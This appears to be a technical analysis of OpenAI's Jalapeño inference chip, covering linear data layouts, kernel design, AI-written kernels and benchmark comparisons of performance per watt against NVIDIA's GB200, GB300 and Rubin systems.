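In Zhou and colleagues' example, a GPU holds a 16 × 16 tensor, and each thread stores a 2 × 2 block in four registers. Register 1 adds (0, 1) to the element's position, meaning no rows down and one column across. Thread 9 adds (2, 2), and warp 0, the first group of 32 threads, adds nothing. Register 1 of thread 9 therefore holds the element in row 2, column 3, counting from zero.

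The same method can describe slices of memory. OpenAI has not published Jalapeño's layouts, so this example is made up. Four slices each store a 2 × 2 block of a 4 × 4 matrix. In the table, 2:3 means slice 2, position 3.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0:0 | 0:1 | 1:0 | 1:1 |
| Row 1 | 0:2 | 0:3 | 1:2 | 1:3 |
| Row 2 | 2:0 | 2:1 | 3:0 | 3:1 |
| Row 3 | 2:2 | **2:3** | 3:2 | 3:3 |

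The low bit of the position moves one column across, and the high bit moves one row down. The low bit of the slice number moves two columns across, and the high bit moves two rows down. Position 3 is 11 in binary and slice 2 is 10, so the element at 2:3 is at

**(0, 1) ⊕ (1, 0) ⊕ (2, 0) = (3, 1)**

where ⊕ means XOR, applied to the rows and columns separately.

Suppose the next operation needs one complete row on each slice. The element at (3, 1) must then move from slice 2 to slice 3. The two layouts differ only in that the high bit of the position and the low bit of the slice number are swapped. Slices 0 and 1 therefore exchange half their elements, slices 2 and 3 do the same, and no other elements move between slices. Each layout is a matrix of zeros and ones, so the compiler can work out such an exchange by multiplying one matrix by the inverse of the other.

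Triton's older system needed separate code to convert between each pair of layouts, or up to 90 conversions for ten layouts. Zhou and colleagues report that 12% of the bugs filed against Triton concerned layouts. Linear layouts fixed many of these bugs and made GPU kernels 7% faster on average across 265 benchmark cases, and 40% faster in the best one. They also shorten programs. One way of rearranging data to speed up multiplication by 4-bit weights, which took several thousand lines in an earlier framework, now takes five lines of Python.

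On Jalapeño, an abstraction called TensorInfo records the layout of each tensor. Shan and colleagues think it is a set of linear layouts designed for the chip. If so, tile dimensions must be powers of two, as they must with Triton's linear layouts. A kernel would have to pad a slice's 45-column share of a GPT-OSS 120B matrix to 64 columns or split it into several smaller tiles.

### From prefetch to exchange

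OpenAI has not published a kernel for Jalapeño either, but the account by Shan and colleagues and Triton's tutorials suggest how one would run. In a simplified example with a single token, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix is divided by rows among the 64 slices, and each slice runs one program. Each slice stores 64 rows, or 139 KB in MXFP4, which its program treats as four tiles of 1,024 columns. After a delay assumed to be 0.5 microseconds, each tile takes 0.14 microseconds to transfer at 241 GB/s.

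The program first requests all four tiles, ideally while the previous operation is still running. It then waits at a semaphore until the first tile is in the core's cache. Instructions that don't need the tile can continue in the meantime, because the core can execute out of order.

When the tile arrives, the matrix engine multiplies it by the slice's 64 values from the token, which gives 1,024 partial sums. The program sends these sums to the collective network to be added to those from the other 63 slices, and starts on the second tile during the exchange. After the fourth tile, the program requests weights for the next matrix and waits for the last totals. The vector units then perform any step that comes between the two matrices, and the cycle repeats.

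A program that requested each of the four tiles only when it was ready to use it would need 2.6 microseconds for the matrix. Requesting all four at the start reduces this to 1.1 microseconds, and requesting them during the previous operation reduces it to 0.6.

How far ahead a program should fetch data depends on the hardware. In Triton's GPU example, making room for four tiles in local memory instead of three sped up the kernel by 12% on Blackwell but did not help on Hopper. Jalapeño's programmers have to find such settings for their chip, and possibly again for its successors.

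### Keeping the loop on the chip

On most systems, the host processor launches the kernels for each pass through the model, so it is involved in generating every token. OpenAI instead uses what it calls a "gigakernel", a single megakernel that contains the model and loops on the chip. TechInsights likewise describes a kernel that contains the entire inference loop, with little involvement from the host.

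Besides multiplying matrices, such a loop must choose the next token from the model's probabilities, add the new keys and values to the KV cache, and feed the token back into the first layer. The host still supplies prompts and collects answers.

The saving depends on how long each pass takes. Suppose, for illustration, that returning to the host takes 20 microseconds. GPT-OSS 120B takes 0.69 milliseconds per token at its fastest on Jalapeño, so one return per token would add about 3%. The draft model in the earlier example of speculative decoding takes 34 microseconds per turn, so a return after each turn would add almost 60%. The on-chip loop should therefore help more once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, which it did not use in the August benchmarks.

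Slow signalling between cores can cancel a megakernel's advantage on a GPU. Jalapeño's collective network should avoid this, although OpenAI has not published a comparison with and without the loop. Answers end at different times, so the program has to replace finished conversations regularly to keep its batch full. OpenAI has not explained how new requests join a loop already running.

### Kernels written by AI

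At first, OpenAI's engineers worked closely with the AI on each kernel. Shan and colleagues report that a larger internal version of Codex later took over much of the work. It starts from a correct but slow kernel and looks for faster versions. Correctness checks reject wrong results, and OpenAI also built a sanitizer, a tool that watches a running program for errors. The sanitizer matters when synchronisation is explicit, because a kernel with a missing wait may give the right answer almost every time and so pass the correctness checks.

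OpenAI can test versions without a chip by running them on a simulator called "chilisim", which predicts performance to within 5% of that measured on hardware. That is accurate enough to discard a version that is 20% slower than another, but not to choose reliably between two that differ by 3%. For close cases, engineers need real chips and traces that show which unit was waiting and when. Tracing was limited on the A0 silicon and is much better on B0.

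DeepSeek R1 was a good test of this process because OpenAI had no kernel for the model's compressed form of attention until it began the benchmark. Codex wrote one without help from the kernel engineers. OpenAI says Codex brought GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models, to high performance within two months. None was in Jalapeño's original production plan. Kimi K2.5 uses the same form of attention as DeepSeek R1, so the three models were not entirely separate problems.

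OpenAI also found that AI-written code for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its own experts' code. The speedup for the whole model is smaller. If those blocks took up 60% of the time for each token, for example, the model would run 25–36% faster. OpenAI has not said how long the experts spent on their versions. Because the chip is so new, the experts' code had probably been tuned far less than the standard kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs, so the result does not show that AI would speed up mature GPU code by as much.

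### New kernels for each model family

OpenAI acknowledges that each new model family still needs new kernels and its own optimisations. This would be a serious burden for a company selling chips to the public, because its customers run thousands of different models. The task is easier for OpenAI because it can concentrate on the few models that serve most of its traffic, and it knows their designs long before release.

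Shan and colleagues consider the software already proven and think OpenAI's models can quickly catch up with rivals that started earlier. They argue that if Jalapeño succeeds, it will show that the industry has worried too much about perfect, universal compilers. But OpenAI's method also depends on a good compiler. Linear layouts guarantee that data conversions are correct, so an AI doesn't have to find errors in them by testing.

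TechInsights, by contrast, calls the maturity of the software a weak point. OpenAI said in August that it was still maturing the software and validating performance on more models. Throughput at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks, which supports both views, since OpenAI can improve its kernels quickly but the earlier ones had left much of the chip's speed unused.

Besides kernels, the software includes OpenAI's serving engine, Teacup, which in production has to route requests, find and reuse the caches of earlier conversations, and move caches out of HBM when it fills up. Shan and colleagues point out that the single requests in the August tests did not exercise these functions. NVIDIA and AMD had already published results on AgentX, which does exercise them, for newer and larger models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The evidence that AI can write fast kernels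 for Jalapeño is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the complete system is ready for heavy use.

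## Measured speed and performance per watt

OpenAI measured Jalapeño with SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes it as an open-source test that runs continuously on hundreds of chips. InferenceX varies the number of requests a system handles at once, then records how many tokens the system produces and how fast each user receives them. The best results form a curve that shows the trade-off between throughput and speed for each user.

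OpenAI chose the version of the test in which each request has about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. It ran GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 on Jalapeño without speculative decoding and divided the throughput by the chips' rated power. The ratings are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for NVIDIA's GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI took the figures for Jalapeño's rivals from the best InferenceX results as of July 2026. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) explains that SemiAnalysis publishes the logs behind such results and validates accuracy at every point. All the Jalapeño figures came from OpenAI. Shan and colleagues verified the InferenceX runs in person in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full suite.

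The visit makes it unlikely that the speeds are wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI keeps the chip for itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, noted on the day of publication that OpenAI had run the tests itself and compared its chip with a superseded part. OpenAI is also one of several companies that SemiAnalysis thanks for supporting InferenceX.

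### Results on the three models

| Model | Chip | Peak throughput, tokens/s per kW | Lowest end-to-end latency | Lowest time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Jalapeño | 85,448 | 1.03 s | 0.69 ms |
| | GB200 | 44,960 | 1.80 s | 1.87 ms |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jalapeño | 19,641 | 1.65 s | 1.43 ms |
| | GB300 | 11,781 | 5.99 s | 5.90 ms |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jalapeño | 18,195 | 1.56 s | 1.44 ms |
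| | GB300 | 11,862 | 5.31 s | 5.48 ms |

Each column gives a chip's best result at any setting, so neither chip reached its peak throughput and its lowest latency at the same time. At peak throughput, Jalapeño's output per kilowatt is 1.9 times the other chip's on GPT-OSS, 1.7 times on DeepSeek R1 and 1.5 times on Kimi K2.5. Shan and colleagues report that, on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every NVIDIA, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

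OpenAI counts throughput in "mixed" tokens, which appear to include both the prompt and the answer. That would make about eight in nine of them prompt tokens, so peak throughput depends heavily on prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Jalapeño's peak 4-bit arithmetic speed per watt is 79% higher than the GB300's, which is enough to account for leads of 67% and 53% even if the memory slices and the collective network contributed nothing.

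Those features should matter more for the time between tokens, where Jalapeño is 2.7 to 4.1 times as fast. This time makes up most of the end-to-end latency. On DeepSeek R1, a thousand tokens at 1.43 milliseconds each take 1.43 seconds of the 1.65-second total.

GPT-OSS is a partial exception. Jalapeño is 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 between tokens but only 1.7 times as fast for the complete answer, which suggests that it is slow to produce the first token. The GB200 finished in 1.80 seconds and would need 1.87 to generate 1,000 tokens, so the answers must average fewer than 1,000. If they average 900, the GB200 takes about 0.1 seconds to produce the first token and Jalapeño about 0.4. The arithmetic for the prompt should take only a small part of that 0.4 seconds, so most of the wait probably comes from software or the choice of settings. OpenAI did not publish the time to the first token,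 and the lowest figures in the two columns may come from different runs.

### Output per watt and output per chip

Multiplying each result by the chip's power rating gives the throughput of one package.

| Peak tokens/s per package | Jalapeño | NVIDIA | Jalapeño compared with NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | 11% more |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | 17% less |
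| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | 23% less |

A GB300 package therefore produces more than a Jalapeño on the two larger models, but it has two compute dies and twice the power rating. To match 1,000 GB300s on DeepSeek R1, OpenAI would need about 1,200 Jalapeños, with a combined power rating of 840 kilowatts instead of 1,400. That trade favors a company short of electricity, though it has to buy, connect and maintain more packages.

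The same results can be expressed as energy. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules per second, so at peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 each token takes

**1,000 ÷ 19,641 = 0.051 joules on Jalapeño**

**1,000 ÷ 11,781 = 0.085 joules on the GB300**

A complete request of 9,000 tokens takes about 460 joules on Jalapeño and 760 on the GB300. With one megawatt of rated chip power, an operator could process roughly 2,200 such requests per second on Jalapeño and 1,300 on the GB300.

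### Where a factor of 104 comes from

OpenAI also reported much larger leads in throughput per kilowatt, of 54 times on GPT-OSS, 104 times on DeepSeek R1 and 56 times on Kimi K2.5. For each model, it compared the systems at the fastest speed per user that the NVIDIA system had reached.

| | Speed per user, tokens/s | Jalapeño, tokens/s per kW | Share of its own peak | NVIDIA, tokens/s per kW | Share of its own peak |
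|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 22,935 | 27% | 427 | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 12,258 | 62% | 118 | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 6,744 | 37% | 120 | 1% |

NVIDIA's chips lose about 99% of their peak efficiency at these settings because they are handling very few requests at once. The DeepSeek R1 figures are consistent with a group of eight GB300s working on a single request. Eight chips have a combined rating of 11.2 kilowatts, so at 118 tokens per second per kilowatt they process about 1,320 tokens per second. One request takes 5.99 seconds, and in that time the chips process about 7,900 tokens, which is close to the size of one request. Shan and colleagues confirm that the GB200 result for GPT-OSS came from a run that handled one request at a time.

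At this setting, Jalapeño's throughput per package is 52 times the GB300's, so eight Jalapeños could serve roughly 50 users at the speed at which eight GB300s serve one. Per watt of rated power, the ratio is 104. Each token takes 8.5 joules on the GB300 and 0.08 on Jalapeño.

The measurement is sound, but the size of the ratio depends on the speed at which OpenAI chose to make it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, describe the same effect in their comparison of Rubin with the GB300, where the ratio grows sharply at the highest speed because the GB300 is at the last, barely viable point on its curve. In OpenAI's comparison, the GB300 would have no result at a slightly higher speed, so the ratio would be undefined. At lower speeds, the ratio shrinks quickly. On Kimi K2.5, the lead is 56 times at 182 tokens per second per user and, according to Shan and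 colleagues, a little over nine times at 100. It is 1.5 times when each chip runs at its peak throughput.

On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño gives every user 169 tokens per second and still produces 4% more tokens per kilowatt than the GB300 does at its most efficient setting. This supports OpenAI's claim that it can offer "fast-mode inference at efficiencies previously available only in batched mode". The claim holds less well for the other two models, where Jalapeño at the matched speeds reaches 51% of the GB200's peak efficiency on GPT-OSS and 57% of the GB300's on Kimi K2.5.

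### Which watts to count

Dividing throughput by rated power can favour one chip if the two use different shares of their ratings. At 550 watts, the upper limit that OpenAI gave for Jalapeño's sustained power, its peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 would be 25,000 tokens per second per measured kilowatt, compared with 19,641 per rated kilowatt. OpenAI did not publish the equivalent measurement for the GB300. If the GB300 also used 79% of its rating, or 1,100 watts, Jalapeño's lead would stay at 1.7 times. The GB300 would have to do the same work with 660 watts, less than half its rating, to erase that lead.

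NVIDIA's newer benchmark results (NVIDIA, 2026) list 60 kilowatts for 48 GB300s, or 1,250 watts each, in a test of long agent sessions. This may be an allowance rather than a meter reading, because NVIDIA calls it "provisioned" power in one place and "operating" power in another. The GB300s were also lightly loaded, with one request per chip. The figure is therefore inconclusive, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI's use of rated power made Jalapeño look better than it should.

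Jalapeño's lead over the GB200 in performance per watt on GPT-OSS falls from 1.9 times to 1.6 times when the rest of the system is counted. Hosts, switches and power losses add proportionally more to Jalapeño's power use than to the GB200's.

SemiAnalysis's "all-in utility" figures also include the power a datacentre uses for cooling and loses in its own electrical systems. As Ibarra and colleagues explain, SemiAnalysis applies the same overhead to all liquid-cooled chips, so including it does not change the ranking. In Shan and colleagues' main chart, which uses all-in power, Jalapeño led the other chips across almost the whole curve, even though they used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not.

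### Software on the two sides

Reports of the Hot Chips talk disagree about whether the NVIDIA systems used speculative decoding. ServeTheHome wrote that they did, but OpenAI labels all of its published charts as single-token prediction, meaning without speculative decoding. ServeTheHome's account of the slides supports OpenAI's labels, because it describes a separate comparison with a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 that used speculative decoding, where Jalapeño's margin was narrower than in the comparison without it.

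In that separate test, Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times in peak throughput and from 3.6 times to 2.2 times in end-to-end latency. These changes imply that speculative decoding cut the GB300's latency from 5.99 seconds to about 3.6 seconds but raised its peak throughput by only about a tenth. This is expected because the technique saves time when a chip is waiting for memory, but little when its arithmetic units are already busy.

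Speculative decoding should help Jalapeño too, but the three- to fivefold improvement in latency that OpenAI expects seems optimistic for this test. On the GB300, it reduced the latency of complete requests, which also include prefill, by a factor of only about 1.7. With the same improvement on Jalapeño, the GB300's latency would again be about 3.6 times Jalapeño's.

The systems also differed in how much work had gone into their kernels. OpenAI tuned Jalapeño's kernels individually for the three models. InferenceX mostly uses public recipes for the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang, because SemiAnalysis wants to measure the performance that customers get. Specialized code can make GPUs much faster for single users. With such code, eight B200s reached 500 tokens per second on GLM-5, three times the GB300's best speed on DeepSeek R1 in OpenAI's comparison. The models and number formats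 differ, so this does not show that a GB300 could triple its speed, but some of Jalapeño's lead in latency may come from kernel tuning alone.

Public software is the fair baseline for most GPU buyers, but OpenAI can also write its own kernels for NVIDIA's chips. OpenAI has not published a comparison of Jalapeño with GPUs running its best production code, which would be the comparison most relevant to its decision to build the chip.

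### Longer sessions

OpenAI's test consists of separate requests of nearly the same length, which is very different from the traffic coding agents produce. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 sessions with the agent Claude Code and replay them in AgentX, with the original pauses for tool calls. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens.

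Most of that input is earlier conversation, whose KV cache the system can reuse. The system's speed therefore depends on how many caches it can keep and whether it sends each request to the chips that hold the right one. Quilici and colleagues compared two GPUs that differ mainly in memory capacity, the B200 and the larger-memory B300. With 384 agents at once, a server of B300s had 91% of the earlier tokens cached in HBM. A server of B200s had only 73% there, even with only 196 agents, and had to fetch nearly 20% from the host's ordinary memory.

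Jalapeño has less HBM per package than the GB300 but about 50% more per watt, which should help with long sessions. Its host memory looks small relative to its HBM. Serving software usually keeps a copy in host memory of every cache it writes to HBM, and Quilici and colleagues find that this works best when the host has 1.5 to 3 times as much room for caches as the HBM. Eight Jalapeños running Kimi K2.5 would have about 1.3 TB of HBM left for caches, and their host has 1.5 TB of memory in total. The ratio would therefore be at most 1.1, and most of the host memory would hold duplicates. OpenAI may manage its caches differently, but the August tests did not measure this.

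On other hardware, good results on short requests have not reliably predicted performance in agent sessions. AMD's MI355X ran short requests on Kimi K3 from the day of the model's release, but Quilici and colleagues found the public vLLM software on it completely unusable for realistic sessions in the first week. On a GB200 system running MiniMax M3, one configuration reused only 28.8% of earlier tokens when 96% were reusable, because it kept sending sessions to chips that did not hold those sessions' caches. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* lists other overheads that the short test does not show, including scheduling and converting text into tokens.

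The short test excludes caching and routing, so it measures the chip and its kernels more directly, which is what OpenAI most needed to check on its first silicon. The result is good evidence that Jalapeño can run a model fast, but it is of limited use for estimating how many coding agents a megawatt of Jalapeños could support.

### Larger models

The three models are also older and smaller than those now in common use. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July that few people still used DeepSeek R1. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.5. In MXFP4, those weights would fill the memory of more than six Jalapeños before any caches were added. Shan and colleagues point out that larger and newer models are harder to bring up on a new chip.

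OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage widened further on the company's own frontier models, and suggests that the architecture becomes more valuable as workloads grow. The public results do not show this trend. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with the same rival on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, and Jalapeño's lead was smaller on Kimi, the larger model, in every measure OpenAI published. Two models are too few to establish the opposite trend, and differences in kernel tuning could explain the change. OpenAI has released no figures from the internal tests behind its claim about frontier models.

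In a demonstration, OpenAI's engineers showed Shan and colleagues the company's coding tool running an internal model at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. At Hot Chips, OpenAI claimed less than a millisecond per token on frontier models at economical throughput. The two speeds may be for different models, and neither came with a throughput figure or a competitor's result for comparison.

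### Against Rubin

Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. NVIDIA was already starting to ship Rubin systems in August.

The Rubin results available then came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that reported ten times the GB200's tokens per megawatt on DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues found that this ratio used GB200 results from 2025, with year-old software. Rubin produced nearly twice as many output tokens per megawatt as the GB300 did in results from July 2026, at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user. The ratio rose to about four at 200 tokens per second and 5.4 at 300, the highest speed the GB300 could reach. CoreWeave ran the tests on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified the results.

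Shan and colleagues compare these figures with Jalapeño's DeepSeek R1 results. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin, even though Rubin used speculative decoding and separate pools for prefill and decode. They consider the comparison fair because both chips were at an early stage. OpenAI completed its tape-out a month after NVIDIA, so Jalapeño's software had progressed faster.

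Jalapeño's advantage over Rubin is less certain where users can accept slow answers. There, Rubin's output per megawatt was nearly twice that of a GB300 with speculative decoding, while Jalapeño's peak lead over such a GB300 was 1.5 times. These ratios favor Rubin in large-batch work, but they do not settle the question, because the Rubin test counted output tokens per megawatt of site power and the Jalapeño test counted all tokens per kilowatt of chip rating. They still suggest that Jalapeño leads Rubin mainly at higher speeds, as the two chips' ratios of memory bandwidth to arithmetic would predict.

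Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates the total cost of ownership, which covers hardware, electricity and the datacentre, at $3.57 per hour for each Rubin GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million output tokens at 350 tokens per second per user, a speed that neither the GB300 nor the GB200 can reach.

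If Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin but the same output per dollar, a megawatt of Jalapeños must cost more to own. That is plausible despite Broadcom's lower margin, because a megawatt powers more Jalapeño packages, each with a large die and six stacks of expensive memory. The trade suits OpenAI because it is limited more by power than by money, but a company limited more by money would have less reason to prefer the chip.

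Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to lower Jalapeño's cost per token further, since it generally cuts that cost by a factor of three to five. The saving should be greatest at high speeds. The GB300 gains about a tenth from speculative decoding at peak throughput, which suggests that Jalapeño would save far less in large batches. The B0 revision is expected to improve performance per watt by 25%, which should help at every speed.

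### Results since August

OpenAI does not appear to have published new benchmark results for Jalapeño since August, while NVIDIA has published two sets for Rubin. Using AgentX, NVIDIA measured Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 30 times the GB300's on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed this result. NVIDIA also notes that InferenceX's fixed-length test, which OpenAI used, is now in "maintenance mode".

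The second set came in November from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, which also uses long agent sessions. On Kimi K3, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens per second, NVIDIA reported these results:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| System power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
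| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Joules per token | 2.4 | 27 |

Rubin's lead over the GB300 is elevenfold. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's was still provisional. Like OpenAI's 104-fold figure, this lead is measured against a chip running far from its most efficient setting, since the GB300 was handling only one request per chip. The joules per token are much higher than in OpenAI's tests, mainly because the conversations are far longer and the throughput appears to count only generated tokens. Placing Jalapeño in this table would require running the same sessions on it.

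These results make the August comparison with Rubin less certain. In July, Rubin's lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 was two to five times. The later leads of 11 and 30 times come from newer models and longer sessions, which benefit more from Rubin's extra memory, so they do not measure how much Rubin's software has improved. They do show that Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is much larger on the kind of work OpenAI built Jalapeño for than on the test OpenAI published.

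InferenceX now also includes Google's TPU. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the Ironwood TPU had up to 50% better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300 in their September tests. The tests used 8-bit numbers and single requests on Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. Jalapeño's published results are for other models, and two of the three are explicitly in 4 bits. The chip does arithmetic four times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, so an 8-bit test would probably be harder for it. Because of these differences, the Ironwood result can't be used to rank the two chips.
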